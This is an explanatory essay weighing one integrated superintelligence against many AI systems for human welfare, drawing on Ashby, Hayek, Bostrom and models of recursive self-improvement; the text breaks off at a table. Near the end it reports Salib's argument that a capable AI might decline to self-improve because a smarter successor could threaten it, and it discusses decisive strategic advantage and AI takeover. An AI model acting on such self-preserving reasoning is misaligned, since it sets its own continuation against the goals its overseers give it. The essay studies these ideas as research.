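# One Advanced Intelligence or Many: Rival Accounts of What Would Best Serve Human Welfare

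## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems, more capable than large human organisations across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers who think machines may reach that level disagree about what form a superintelligence should take. Some expect, or hope for, one system that reasons across every domain. Others would rather have a wide range of systems, each limited to a job it does well, or a society in which many AIs and humans bargain, compete and govern one another. The choice matters for human welfare because it affects who decides between good things when they conflict, and how far a mistake spreads.

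In a pandemic, a government can slow the spread of a new respiratory virus by closing ports and schools. Closing ports delays shipments of grain and fertiliser, so food prices rise some months later, perhaps in countries with few infections. When schools close, children miss lessons and some of their parents, including nurses, have to stay at home.

Suppose one integrated system manages all of this. It has one memory and one set of goals, so it can connect a school closure in one district with a shortage of nurses in the next, and reopen that school first. To do so, it needs a figure for how much infection risk is worth accepting for a month of a child's schooling, and it applies that figure everywhere. If the figure is wrong, the same error affects the ports, the clinics and the classrooms at once.

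Suppose the government instead uses many specialised systems, for forecasting infections, designing vaccines, scheduling ships and planning lessons. Each may outperform every human expert at its task. None is assigned to weigh schooling against infection, so that decision is left to ministers or to prices, or nobody makes it. A flaw in the shipping software may well affect only shipping. But neither the infection forecast nor the lesson plan covers the nurse with a child at home, so someone has to notice her situation.

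### Four questions inside "one or many"

The phrase "one system or many" combines four questions: how many systems there are, how many independent decision-makers there are, how many sets of goals they have, and whether somebody designed the arrangement or it grew out of many separate choices. The answer to one question often does not determine the answers to the others.

A company could run thousands of copies of one AI model. An engineer would count thousands of systems, but if all the copies work for the company, there is one decision-maker with one set of goals. If the company rents each copy to a different customer, the same software serves thousands of decision-makers, each with their own goals. A world government that relied on narrow AI systems for tax, medicine and transport would have many systems under a single authority.

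The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls that last kind of world a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and could control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and so could a democratic world republic or a dictatorship. A singleton could contain many agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. It could also exist without a ruler. If every advanced culture came to accept the same basic values, those cultures together would form an agency in Bostrom's broad sense. The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers, human or artificial, remain at the highest level.

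| Arrangement | Systems | Independent decision-makers | Sets of goals | Designed or emergent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One integrated AI runs the world's affairs | One | One | One | Designed |
| A company runs thousands of copies of a model for its own ends | Thousands | One, the company | One | Designed |
| A democratic world government uses narrow AI systems | Many | One at the highest level | Many, among its citizens | Designed |
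| Firms and households buy AI services in a market | Many | Many | Many | Mostly emergent |
| All cultures converge on the same values (Bostrom) | Many | One, in Bostrom's broad sense | One | Emergent |

The number of systems is mostly an engineering matter that affects cost, speed and what breaks when something fails. The number of decision-makers bears more directly on welfare because it affects whether anyone outside can stop a mistake. The number of goals affects whose idea of a good life the systems serve. If an arrangement emerges without a designer, proof that another would be better may change nothing unless someone can change the outcome. So what will probably happen and what would be good need separate arguments. Bostrom, for example, thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, but says singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

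Even the number of systems may stop being meaningful. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. There might then be no useful answer to whether two such minds are one or two at a given moment. We could still ask how many independent decision-makers there are, because that question is about who can overrule whom.

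### Superintelligence, agents and alignment

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, gives one measure of what "more capable than large human organisations" could mean. It places human-level AI at roughly the performance of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report limits the experts to 2010 technology so that they can't win by building a superintelligence first. Systems such as AlphaGo, which surpassed people at the board game Go, don't count as superintelligence because their skill covers one domain.

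By this definition, a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so forecasting superintelligence does not by itself mean forecasting one mind. Genewein and colleagues set the bar high partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a collective begins. They also considered a stricter test, under which a system counts only if adding a large group of humans to it makes almost no difference to its performance. They decided against it partly because people would still have to use the system to get results they find worthwhile.

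An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. A program that forecasts infections is not an agent, however accurate the forecast. If it is connected to software that orders vaccines and redirects ships to keep hospital admissions below a target, the combined system is an agent. A system can, at least in principle, be highly capable without being an agent, and much of the case for specialised services depends on that possibility.

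Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it should serve want or would endorse. A system that kept hospital admissions below its target by turning patients away at the door would be misaligned. A single integrated system has one set of goals to align. Many systems can also fail collectively, because each may do exactly what its owner asks while their combined actions hurt everybody, as when every country's purchasing system hoards grain at once.

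### Four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes AI might take from human level to superintelligence. The routes aren't mutually exclusive, and progress on one may speed up the others.

The most familiar route is scaling, which means using larger models, more data and more computing power. The report estimates growth in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times more computation per dollar, investment grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these make 11.25, rounded down to a tenfold gain a year. Ten years of that would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough in principle to run more AI instances than there are people in the world for every instance running today. Each factor is uncertain, the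 trend may not last, and more advanced models may use up much of the gain. Extra compute can go into a bigger model or into more copies of the same model, so scaling can lead to one very large system or to many smaller ones. More copies do not make any single copy cleverer, though they might staff organisations that outperform any human one.

A second possibility is a new paradigm. Today's method is to train a large neural network on human-made data, tune it in several further stages and then mostly freeze it. If that method stops producing better systems, researchers may find another, perhaps with different hardware or a quite different way of learning. Nobody can forecast such a change from past data or say in advance whether it would favour one system or many.

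Superintelligence might also come from collectives of human-level AIs. Such a collective could become a group agent, with its own judgements and goals that may differ from those of its members. A fully automated corporation is one example. Engineers might build a group agent deliberately, or it might emerge from a market in AI services. It might closely direct thousands of copies of one model from the centre, or it might coordinate through auctions and prices. How much a collective gains over its members is an open question. Human groups gain both from working in parallel and from having different specialists. According to Genewein and colleagues, the gains in today's AI groups often come from parallel work alone, and the specialisation is often superficial because the specialists are the same generalist model with different prompts. This is a reason to be cautious about arguing directly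 from the success of human societies to the success of AI ones.

The last route is recursive improvement, in which AI systems improve AI. If each round makes the next one faster, the result could be an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in capability. The report separates three mechanisms. AI systems can write better designs and code for their successors. They can produce data, proofs and tools that later systems learn from, much as people learn from textbooks. They can also divide labour, so that specialisation frees resources for still more specialists. The report gives the example of Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food, even with the same books. Improvement might still slow or stop, because experiments and chip manufacturing take time, and it may stall where nobody can test whether a superhuman system has really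 become better. The report makes no firm forecast and allows that capabilities could explode, taper off fairly quickly, or do anything in between.

Only the route through collectives implies anything about form, and even it doesn't determine whether the collective has a centre. Recursive improvement comes closest to implying a single winner, but only if one project pulls far enough ahead of the others, which depends on the race between projects.

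### What counts as doing people good

Judging what is best for human welfare requires a theory of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. Philosophers usually work with three such theories. Under hedonism, well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Under the preference theory, it consists in getting what one wants. Under objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

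In the pandemic discussed earlier, an AI system could arrange the afternoons of a sixteen-year-old boy whose school has closed. He would have the most fun playing games. He most wants to memorise more digits of pi than anyone else in the country, though he finds the practice dull. Mathematics lessons and long calls with his classmates would give him knowledge and friendship, but at the moment he neither enjoys nor wants them. The hedonist recommends the games, the preference theorist the digits, and the objective-list theorist the lessons and calls. Many preference theorists would add that only informed preferences count, and that the boy might want the lessons if he knew what he will care about at thirty. This helps, but the system, or whoever instructs it, must then work out what he would want, which is much harder than asking him.

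An integrated system with one set of goals has to choose one of these theories, or a fixed mixture of them, for everybody it serves. A market of specialised services lets the boy choose the games, the memory coach or the tutor, but it isn't quite neutral either, because services that respond to requests mostly deliver what people ask for and can pay for. That puts the market close to the preference theory, with more weight on the preferences of people with money. Somebody who believes in an objective list could reasonably object to both arrangements.

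### A single ascending mind, and minds made of parts

Both sides of the argument are older than present-day AI. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the single-mind tradition its central idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. In a passage that Vinge quotes, he added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

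Vinge thought Good had identified the runaway growth in machine intelligence but missed its most disturbing consequence. He wrote that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he thought it might arrive in several ways. Machines might "wake up", large computer networks together with their users might become a superhuman entity, people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain.

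The other tradition starts from the observation that complex things have parts. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) compared two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have a thousand parts each. Telephone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces and joins those. *Chapter 8*, a set of course notes on Simon's argument, counts 111 assemblies per watch. If there is a one per cent chance of a call with each piece added, Hora finishes a given subassembly without a break about nine times in ten, while Tempus gets through a thousand pieces about four times in a hundred thousand. On this argument, complex systems that last will tend to consist of layers of fairly self-contained parts. The ecologist Simon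 Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, lists "near-decomposability" among the paper's main ideas, meaning that parts interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with one another.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, applied this idea to minds in the prologue to *The Society of Mind* (1985). He proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, each mindless by itself, which produce intelligence when they join in the right ways. He called these processes agents, in a much weaker sense than the one defined above, since his agents may be as simple as subroutines.

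The two traditions conflict less than their slogans suggest. Good explained meaning and memory through assemblies of brain cells, and he thought it fairly probable that his machine would have to be "ultraparallel", in a passage reproduced by the online library organism.earth. Vinge expected a strongly superhuman mind to be a society of mind in Minsky's sense, with some very competent members. The parts of Minsky's society make up a single person who makes decisions, so his theory doesn't support a world of many independent powers. Simon's theory doesn't either, because a hierarchy of parts can have one top. Almost everyone agrees that a superintelligence would have parts, but they disagree about whether those parts should serve one set of goals under one authority. Three main answers have emerged.

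On the integrated account, one superintelligence with the right goals, or one authority in charge of it, could settle conflicts that independent powers cannot. On the services account, which the engineer Eric Drexler developed in 2019, bounded AI systems could together do all the useful work while people still decide what to ask for. On the social account, intelligence has always grown among many different minds, and people will fare best where many AIs and humans check one another and no single party makes the final decision on everything.

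## How much one controller can know and manage

People who favour many decision-makers often argue that the modern world is too complex for any single one to run. "Complex" can mean that a system has many parts, that the parts are tightly coupled, so that a change in one soon disturbs the others, or that it changes fast. The government in the pandemic example faces all three. It has thousands of schools and clinics, closures pull nurses out of hospitals, and infections can double within days. But these features don't always occur together. A wheat field contains millions of plants, and a farmer can treat nearly all of them alike. Two signallers on a single-track railway are a tiny system, yet neither can safely act without knowing what the other is doing.

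W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist, helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he argued that a system is hard to control when its controller must counter a wide variety of disturbances. He thought people blame size instead, partly because it is easy to notice and partly because larger systems tend to face more varied disturbances, since each part brings its own uncertainties. But a large system with few distinct disturbances can be easy to manage.

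There is less evidence than one might expect that today's complexity is unprecedented. In *Complexity Rising* (2002), the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam describes societies by a "complexity profile", which counts how many independent behaviours an observer can see at each level of detail. People in an aimless crowd all do different things, but their movements cancel out, so the crowd as a whole does almost nothing. An ancient army has a large but simple effect, because thousands of soldiers do the same thing. A modern company coordinates many people doing different things, so its behaviour is complex even from a distance. Bar-Yam thinks societies have become less like armies and more like companies, especially since the industrial revolution, and that human civilisation now behaves in more complex ways than any one person can.

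His history is qualitative, and his curves are sketches rather than measurements. There are almost certainly more kinds of job and product now than in ancient Rome. But coupling may not have tightened everywhere, because warehouses, insurance and spare capacity loosen it. A village that lived on one harvest depended on the weather more than a city with several food suppliers does. The argument for many decision-makers depends on the disturbances exceeding what one controller can handle, so it doesn't need a historical record.

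### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby showed that the number of responses available to a controller limits how well it can control outcomes. Suppose a controller sees a disturbance and picks a response, and the two together determine the outcome. Suppose also that the same response to different disturbances always produces different outcomes. Then, with D possible disturbances and R possible responses, at least D/R different outcomes remain, because some response must cover at least D/R of the disturbances, and each of those leads to a different outcome. In Ashby's example, a press photographer whose twenty subjects differ in light and distance needs a camera with at least twenty settings to get uniform negatives.

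Suppose the pandemic government looks after ten domains, including ports, clinics and schools. Each week, each domain can independently suffer any one of 100 disturbances. If each domain has its own controller with 50 responses, that controller can at best limit the domain to 100/50 = 2 outcomes, perhaps "on time" and "a day late". Together, the ten controllers can at best limit the results of 100^10 possible combinations of disturbances to 2^10 = 1,024 joint outcomes.

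If one controller replaces the ten but has only 50 commands in all, each fixing what every domain does, at least 100^10/50 = 2 × 10^18 joint outcomes remain. If it instead has 50^10 commands, one for every combination of the ten officials' responses, the minimum falls back to 1,024 and it can do exactly as well as they did. The law's limit therefore depends on capacity, and it favours many controllers only if there is some reason why one can't have as much capacity as ten.

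Ashby preferred to measure variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. The variety left in the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses. The ten domains produce about 66.4 bits of disturbance, and 50^10 commands supply about 56.4 bits of response, which leaves at least 10 bits, or 1,024 outcomes. This capacity is tiny for a computer, since a 56-bit command takes about as much storage as a seven-letter word.

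The controller must also receive enough information to choose the right command. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits per letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, under six per cent of the ten million he would need. In 1956 this was a serious obstacle to central command. A link that carries a million bits a second would deliver all ten million in ten seconds.

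The law is a theorem about tables, so it holds however the controller is built. But its assumption can fail in ways that let a controller manage with fewer responses. If a grain store makes each group of ten harvest sizes produce the same amount of bread, the minimum in that domain falls from D/R to D/(10R), so ten responses can achieve what would otherwise take a hundred. Heylighen and Joslyn's *The Law of Requisite Variety* mentions a bacterium that survives in a fairly complicated environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

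The disturbances may also be less varied than they seem. Suppose one virus causes the trouble in all ten domains, and its severity on a scale of 1 to 100 determines what happens in each. Then only 100 combinations of disturbances are possible, and the controller with 50 commands could hold the whole country to two outcomes. Ashby called such a regularity a constraint and thought finding constraints is the only hope of a controller who can't increase his capacity.

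A controller with too little capacity can also reduce the variety of what has to be controlled. Bar-Yam notes that to plan a city's food supply centrally, a government would have to limit it to a few products in a few shops, and that even then the right goods would often be missing. The plan becomes manageable because people have fewer choices, which matters a great deal for their welfare. An official who checked only how closely results matched the plan might still count it as a success.

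### When a problem splits into parts

The ten domains were independent, so ten officials could manage them without talking to one another. Real domains are rarely independent and are more often nearly decomposable in Herbert Simon's sense, with weak links between them. Ashby thought most systems on Earth have roughly this form. In a herd of cattle, for instance, the animals affect one another much less than the organs within each animal affect one another.

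The disadvantage of splitting control depends on how much information the parts must exchange. Suppose bad weather delays grain, and so do dockers who stay at home because the schools have closed. Each cause has 100 levels, and the total delay is their sum. The port office has enough responses to cancel any total, but it can see only the weather, so it cancels that part of the delay and leaves the dockers' part, which can still take any of its 100 levels. Giving the port office more responses would not help. If the schools office sends it one number a day, which takes less than seven bits, the port office can cancel the whole delay. Two offices with a telephone can then do as well as one large office, without either having to understand the other's work.

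Some problems are hard to divide among separate decision-makers. A nurse sent to one hospital can't work at another, and the best place for her depends on where every other nurse goes, so a daily summary from each hospital may not be enough. Someone then has to plan the whole roster at once, or the hospitals have to approximate the best roster through many rounds of bargaining. In other cases, the offices need very little information but must agree. If two regions choose different railway gauges, passengers will have to change trains at the border, even if each region made a sensible choice for its own trains.

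A split that works for a week may still fail over a year. Closing a school hardly affects the port's business this month, but it may affect how many trained engineers the port can hire in ten years. Near-decomposability is therefore a good reason to delegate most daily decisions while monitoring the slow effects that cross boundaries, and a single authority can do both.

### Must a controller contain a model of the world?

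In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a theorem about regulators that make outcomes as predictable as possible. If such a regulator sometimes gives two different responses to the same state of the world, both must lead to the same outcome, because otherwise it could make outcomes more predictable by favouring one of them. Varying the response therefore gains nothing, and the simplest of the best regulators gives one fixed response to each state. The paper's title seems to imply that a controller would need something like a full copy of society, which would make central control look hopeless, but by "model" Conant and Ashby meant this mapping from states to responses.

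This kind of model is so minimal that a thermostat has one if it switches the heating on when it is cold and off when it is warm. The mathematician John Wentworth, quoted in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, called the claim in Conant and Ashby's title "simply false" under the usual meaning of model-making. The mapping can also lose information. According to Wikipedia's *Good regulator theorem*, Conant and Ashby sometimes wrote of an isomorphism, which preserves every detail, but constructed only a homomorphism, which may merge different states. A regulator can also make a system predictable without achieving a good result, for example by keeping a room at minus forty degrees.

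In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, tried to repair the result. In his version, the regulator first observes the world and only later learns which of many possible goals it must serve. If the range of goals is wide enough, it has to remember everything relevant that it observed, and that memory is much closer to an ordinary model. A scheduler that only ever serves one port can therefore work from a short list of rules, while an integrated system that might have to serve any goal needs a broad understanding of the world. Even that system needs only the distinctions that could change its decisions. The theorem shows that a system serving many goals must retain a lot of information, but it gives no reason to think one system couldn't do so.

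### Bar-Yam's case against hierarchies

Bar-Yam argues against control from the top. In an idealised hierarchy, two workers can coordinate only through a boss they share, so a request between divisions goes up to someone above both and comes back down. Because every response of one part to another must pass through a controller, the coordinated behaviour of the whole can't be more complex than the person at the top. A Roman general could act on a very large scale through his army, but the army couldn't do anything more complicated than he could direct. Organisations that face demands too complicated for one person to direct will fail unless their members can deal with one another directly.

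This is a plausible account of why large bureaucracies struggle, but the limit applies only to coordination that goes through the top. Lower managers can settle local matters without informing anyone above them, and Bar-Yam says real organisations are full of direct contacts between colleagues. His figure for the person at the top also assumes a human. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits a second. At that rate, a general who did nothing but read reports for twelve hours a day would take in about 2.6 million bits, only about a quarter of what Ashby's ten divisions can do. Replacing him with a machine would raise the limit by however many times more information the machine could handle. Bar-Yam considered using a computer to manage a country's oil supply and objected that getting the data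 in and out would often be too difficult. That objection was reasonable in 2002, but it concerns data collection, which has improved enormously since.

His profile also gives some support to central coordination. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, point out that Ashby's condition is necessary but not sufficient, and that it needs a version that accounts for scale. A thousand villages that each stack sandbags in their own way have plenty of variety, but damming the river upstream requires them all to work together on one task. With fixed people and energy, an organisation that gains variety at one scale must lose some at another. The best amount of central direction therefore depends on whether the disturbances are mostly local or mostly large.

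### Hayek's argument from dispersed knowledge

The best-known case against a single planner comes from economics. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that factories and machines could have no real market prices unless they were privately owned, so a planner could not tell which uses were wasteful. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s and 1940s that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets itself. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the board could never have that information.

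Hayek argued that good decisions depend on facts scattered among millions of people, such as which lorry is travelling half empty this afternoon. Some of these facts would be out of date before a report could reach the centre. Others are tacit, so people can use them but can't put them into words, as when a mechanic hears that an engine is wrong. Even if all these facts did arrive, no single mind could process them. And some knowledge doesn't exist until people act. He concluded that the person on the spot should decide, using prices to learn what he needs to know about everyone else. In Bar-Yam's terms, a market price condenses all the dealings over a resource into one changing number. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can use less of it without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a strike.

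Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think advanced AI undermines much of Hayek's argument. Scanning and text recognition turn paper records into data. Systems that learn from recordings of skilled workers can capture some of what those workers can't explain. Machines also find patterns in fraud or protein structures that no local person knew. Walmart's headquarters, with detailed sales data from every shop, may now know more about surplus stock than the shopkeeper Hayek had in mind.

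They model a headquarters and some local managers who must decide how much effort to put into their businesses. When headquarters directs all the assets together, a manager's extra effort becomes λ times as valuable. A manager working alone could realise a share α of that effort's ordinary value. With two managers, central ownership gives a manager an incentive worth λ/6 from working with headquarters. Local ownership gives 1/6 from working with headquarters and α/2 from being able to leave and run the business alone. The manager's incentive is therefore stronger under central ownership whenever λ > 1 + 3α, and headquarters also works at least as hard when it owns everything. But if the manager's knowledge can't be transferred at all, headquarters gains nothing from owning an asset it doesn't know how to use, and local ownership is better, as Hayek concluded.

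They then assume that headquarters can process only K of N businesses. Central ownership is certain to be better if λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)), though it may also be better at lower values of λ. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.1, if headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, coordination has to make effort about 5.5 times as valuable before central ownership is certain to be better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, the figure falls to about 1.1.

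Replying to the paper in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb objects that tacit knowledge is often at headquarters. A restaurant chain's head office knows about marketing and supply chains, while much of what the local manager does is already in the franchise manual. AI could give an independent restaurant owner the head office's skills in forecasting demand and managing stock. In the two-manager model, this means AI can also raise α. If α goes from 0.1 to 0.6, the factor that guarantees a gain from centralising rises from 1.3 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can favour decentralisation when headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, but they expect central coordination to work better where businesses depend heavily on one another. Neither side can settle this from theory, because the answer depends on how widely people can get access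 to the best systems and how much their businesses gain from joint direction.

The early evidence slightly favours centralisation. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of American retail rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent, and they cite studies that link concentration to spending on information technology. But mergers and private equity also contributed, and none of these cases involves AI nearly as advanced as the kind they are writing about. A large firm is also not a planned economy. Walmart can plan its stock partly because it buys at prices that other firms' decisions help to set, and its customers can go elsewhere when the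 plan is bad. Goldfarb also questions drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of one firm.

### What survives if computing is abundant

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede several limits on central control. Rare situations leave few records to learn from, unusual personal tastes are hard to predict, and a signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there must decide for itself. They expect better AI to reduce the first two limits, but the signal delay will remain however intelligent the AI becomes. Still, a rover that acts alone can pursue goals set by headquarters, so these limits mostly support local action rather than independent power.

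Hayek's premise about the creation of knowledge is harder for a planner to overcome. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as caring about the creation of information as much as its use. He also quotes Hayek's remark that the relevant knowledge by its nature "cannot enter into statistics". The newsletter *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* similarly argues that market outcomes come from people choosing and acting. For example, nobody knows whether people in a town will pay four euros for a rye croissant until a baker offers one at that price.

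More computing power doesn't reveal the result of a sale that hasn't happened. A central planner could also run trials, perhaps far more than any town's bakers, but it would lack people who can back an idea it thinks is stupid. If a single system decides which trials are worth running, its blind spots affect all of them. It would also have to infer what people want from what they say or do, and people who know that their answers determine their share have a reason to exaggerate. A faster processor would fix neither problem, but a single authority could reduce both by letting people own businesses, take risks and refuse offers. It would then be keeping much of what Hayek wanted, though it could stop doing so whenever it chose.

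The arguments from sheer capacity are much weaker. Ashby's law will still hold, but a machine with enough responses and enough data can satisfy it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that AI systems may multiply the contingencies that other AI systems have to consider, so controllers might have to keep improving just to keep up. This would make planning hard for a planner with powerful rivals, but it is little reason to think that a planner without rivals would fail, because much of the difficulty comes from the rivals.

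Bar-Yam's limit still applies wherever a person must understand and approve what the machines do. If a minister must check every decision herself, the system can't work faster than she can read. Governments may be tempted to drop the check, or to have her set broad targets and leave the rest to software.

Ashby's book contains a warning about giving a ruler a machine that regulates for him, though Ashby presented it as plain theory. He remarked that by his law, Hitler's supposedly total control over Germany amounted to one man-power, as it would for any ruler who has to do the regulating himself. In the next passage, he showed that a controller with a perfect, obedient regulator gets complete control over the outcome merely by naming the target. A ruler with such a machine would need to supply only the goals, which takes very little capacity. The machine would therefore remove the partial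 protection that people have so far had from a ruler's plans because he could not manage a whole country himself.

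## Whether intelligence will gather in one system

If one ruler can have such a machine, rivals may have one too, unless a single system or project outgrows all the others. The main argument that one will starts from Good's intelligence explosion and has four steps:

1. AI systems can do the research that makes AI systems better.
2. The returns to that research don't fall so fast that the process fizzles out.
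3. The project in front pulls further and further ahead.
4. Its lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.

If each of the argument's four steps has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 24 per cent. One power might still become dominant in another way, such as through a treaty or a merger.

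The best-known dispute about this argument is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson. MIRI published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought a single project could improve its own AI so quickly that nobody else would have time to respond. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could make the world economy grow much faster, but he expected many firms to share in the growth. In his view, capable systems depend on many separate innovations that firms buy, sell and copy, so the leader's advantage need not widen even if AI improves AI.

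### Whether AI can do the research

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three claims: AI can help with AI research, better AI helps more, and the process can keep going by itself. Evidence that AI helps does not establish the other two. A system called The AI Scientist, for example, came up with ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and drafted papers, but it worked in research environments that people had set up.

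There is now plenty of evidence that AI helps with AI research. *RSI Is the New AGI* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude models write 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before it previewed its programming tool, Claude Code. Code output per person rose eightfold, but this is a weak measure of research, because people may write more code than they need when code is easy to produce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a more relevant test, in which Anthropic staff compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time.

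OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. It did not give the starting share, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the current share is large. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), it also remains unclear whether systems that improve their own methods can make frontier research more efficient.

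Peter Salib (2026) raises a different doubt in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He thinks a capable AI would often have good reason not to improve itself, because a smarter successor might threaten it as smarter machines might threaten people. This could restrain a system that makes its own decisions, but it is less likely to restrain one that engineers have trained to do research and instructed to build its successor.

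### How fast the returns fall

Progress might slow even in a fully automated laboratory, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

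In one model, AI progress would keep speeding up, even with no further growth in staff or computing power, if the product of three numbers exceeded 1.

- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which makes this number about 1.
- **The gain in capability from better algorithms** is about 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points.
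- **The gain in research effort from each extra point** is the number nobody has measured well. For the product to exceed 1, it must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which makes the product about 0.56. The gain would need to have been about twelvefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a survey of technical workers that found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent a point.

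But the result is sensitive to the other numbers. A 2026 estimate, which they mention but don't use, puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year rather than threefold. If everything else stays the same, the return to research is then about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which a gain of 9 per cent a point exceeds. They also think the gain per point has been rising. Two of the paper's contributors work at METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and write in its *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The calculation is thus weak evidence that the loop can't yet sustain itself, and little guide to whether it could in two or three years.

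Acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before, so the total gain could never exceed a factor of two.

Experiments may be a tighter limit. In 2024 about 10 per cent of OpenAI's computing for research and development went on final training runs, and most of the rest went on experiments. If research needs thinking and experiments in fairly fixed proportions, a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used a decade of data on four AI companies to try to estimate how far thinking and experiments can replace each other, but Cunningham and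 colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, new ideas for algorithms won't be enough, although AI systems may be able to produce some of the data.

Falling returns don't have to slow progress, according to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), because more contributors can work in parallel and shared results save them from repeating one another's work. If the next improvement takes twice as much work but three times as many AI researchers can work on it, it arrives in two-thirds of the time. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors produces a singularity (growth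 that would reach infinity at a finite date) within six years.

### What a four-month lead is worth

If a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, four months behind, the value of the lead depends on how capability grows. For example, if capability doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable as the rival.

If growth is hyperbolic instead, the ratio of the leader's capability to that of a rival four months behind increases over time. Let the leader's capability be 1/(T − t), where t is the current month and T is the month in which its capability would become infinite. The ratio is then (T − t + 4)/(T − t), which is 16/12, or 1.33, twelve months before T, 5 one month before, and about 120 one day before.

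The table compares four paths, with T set at month 24.

| Growth of capability | Formula | Leader's advantage at month 12 | At month 23 |
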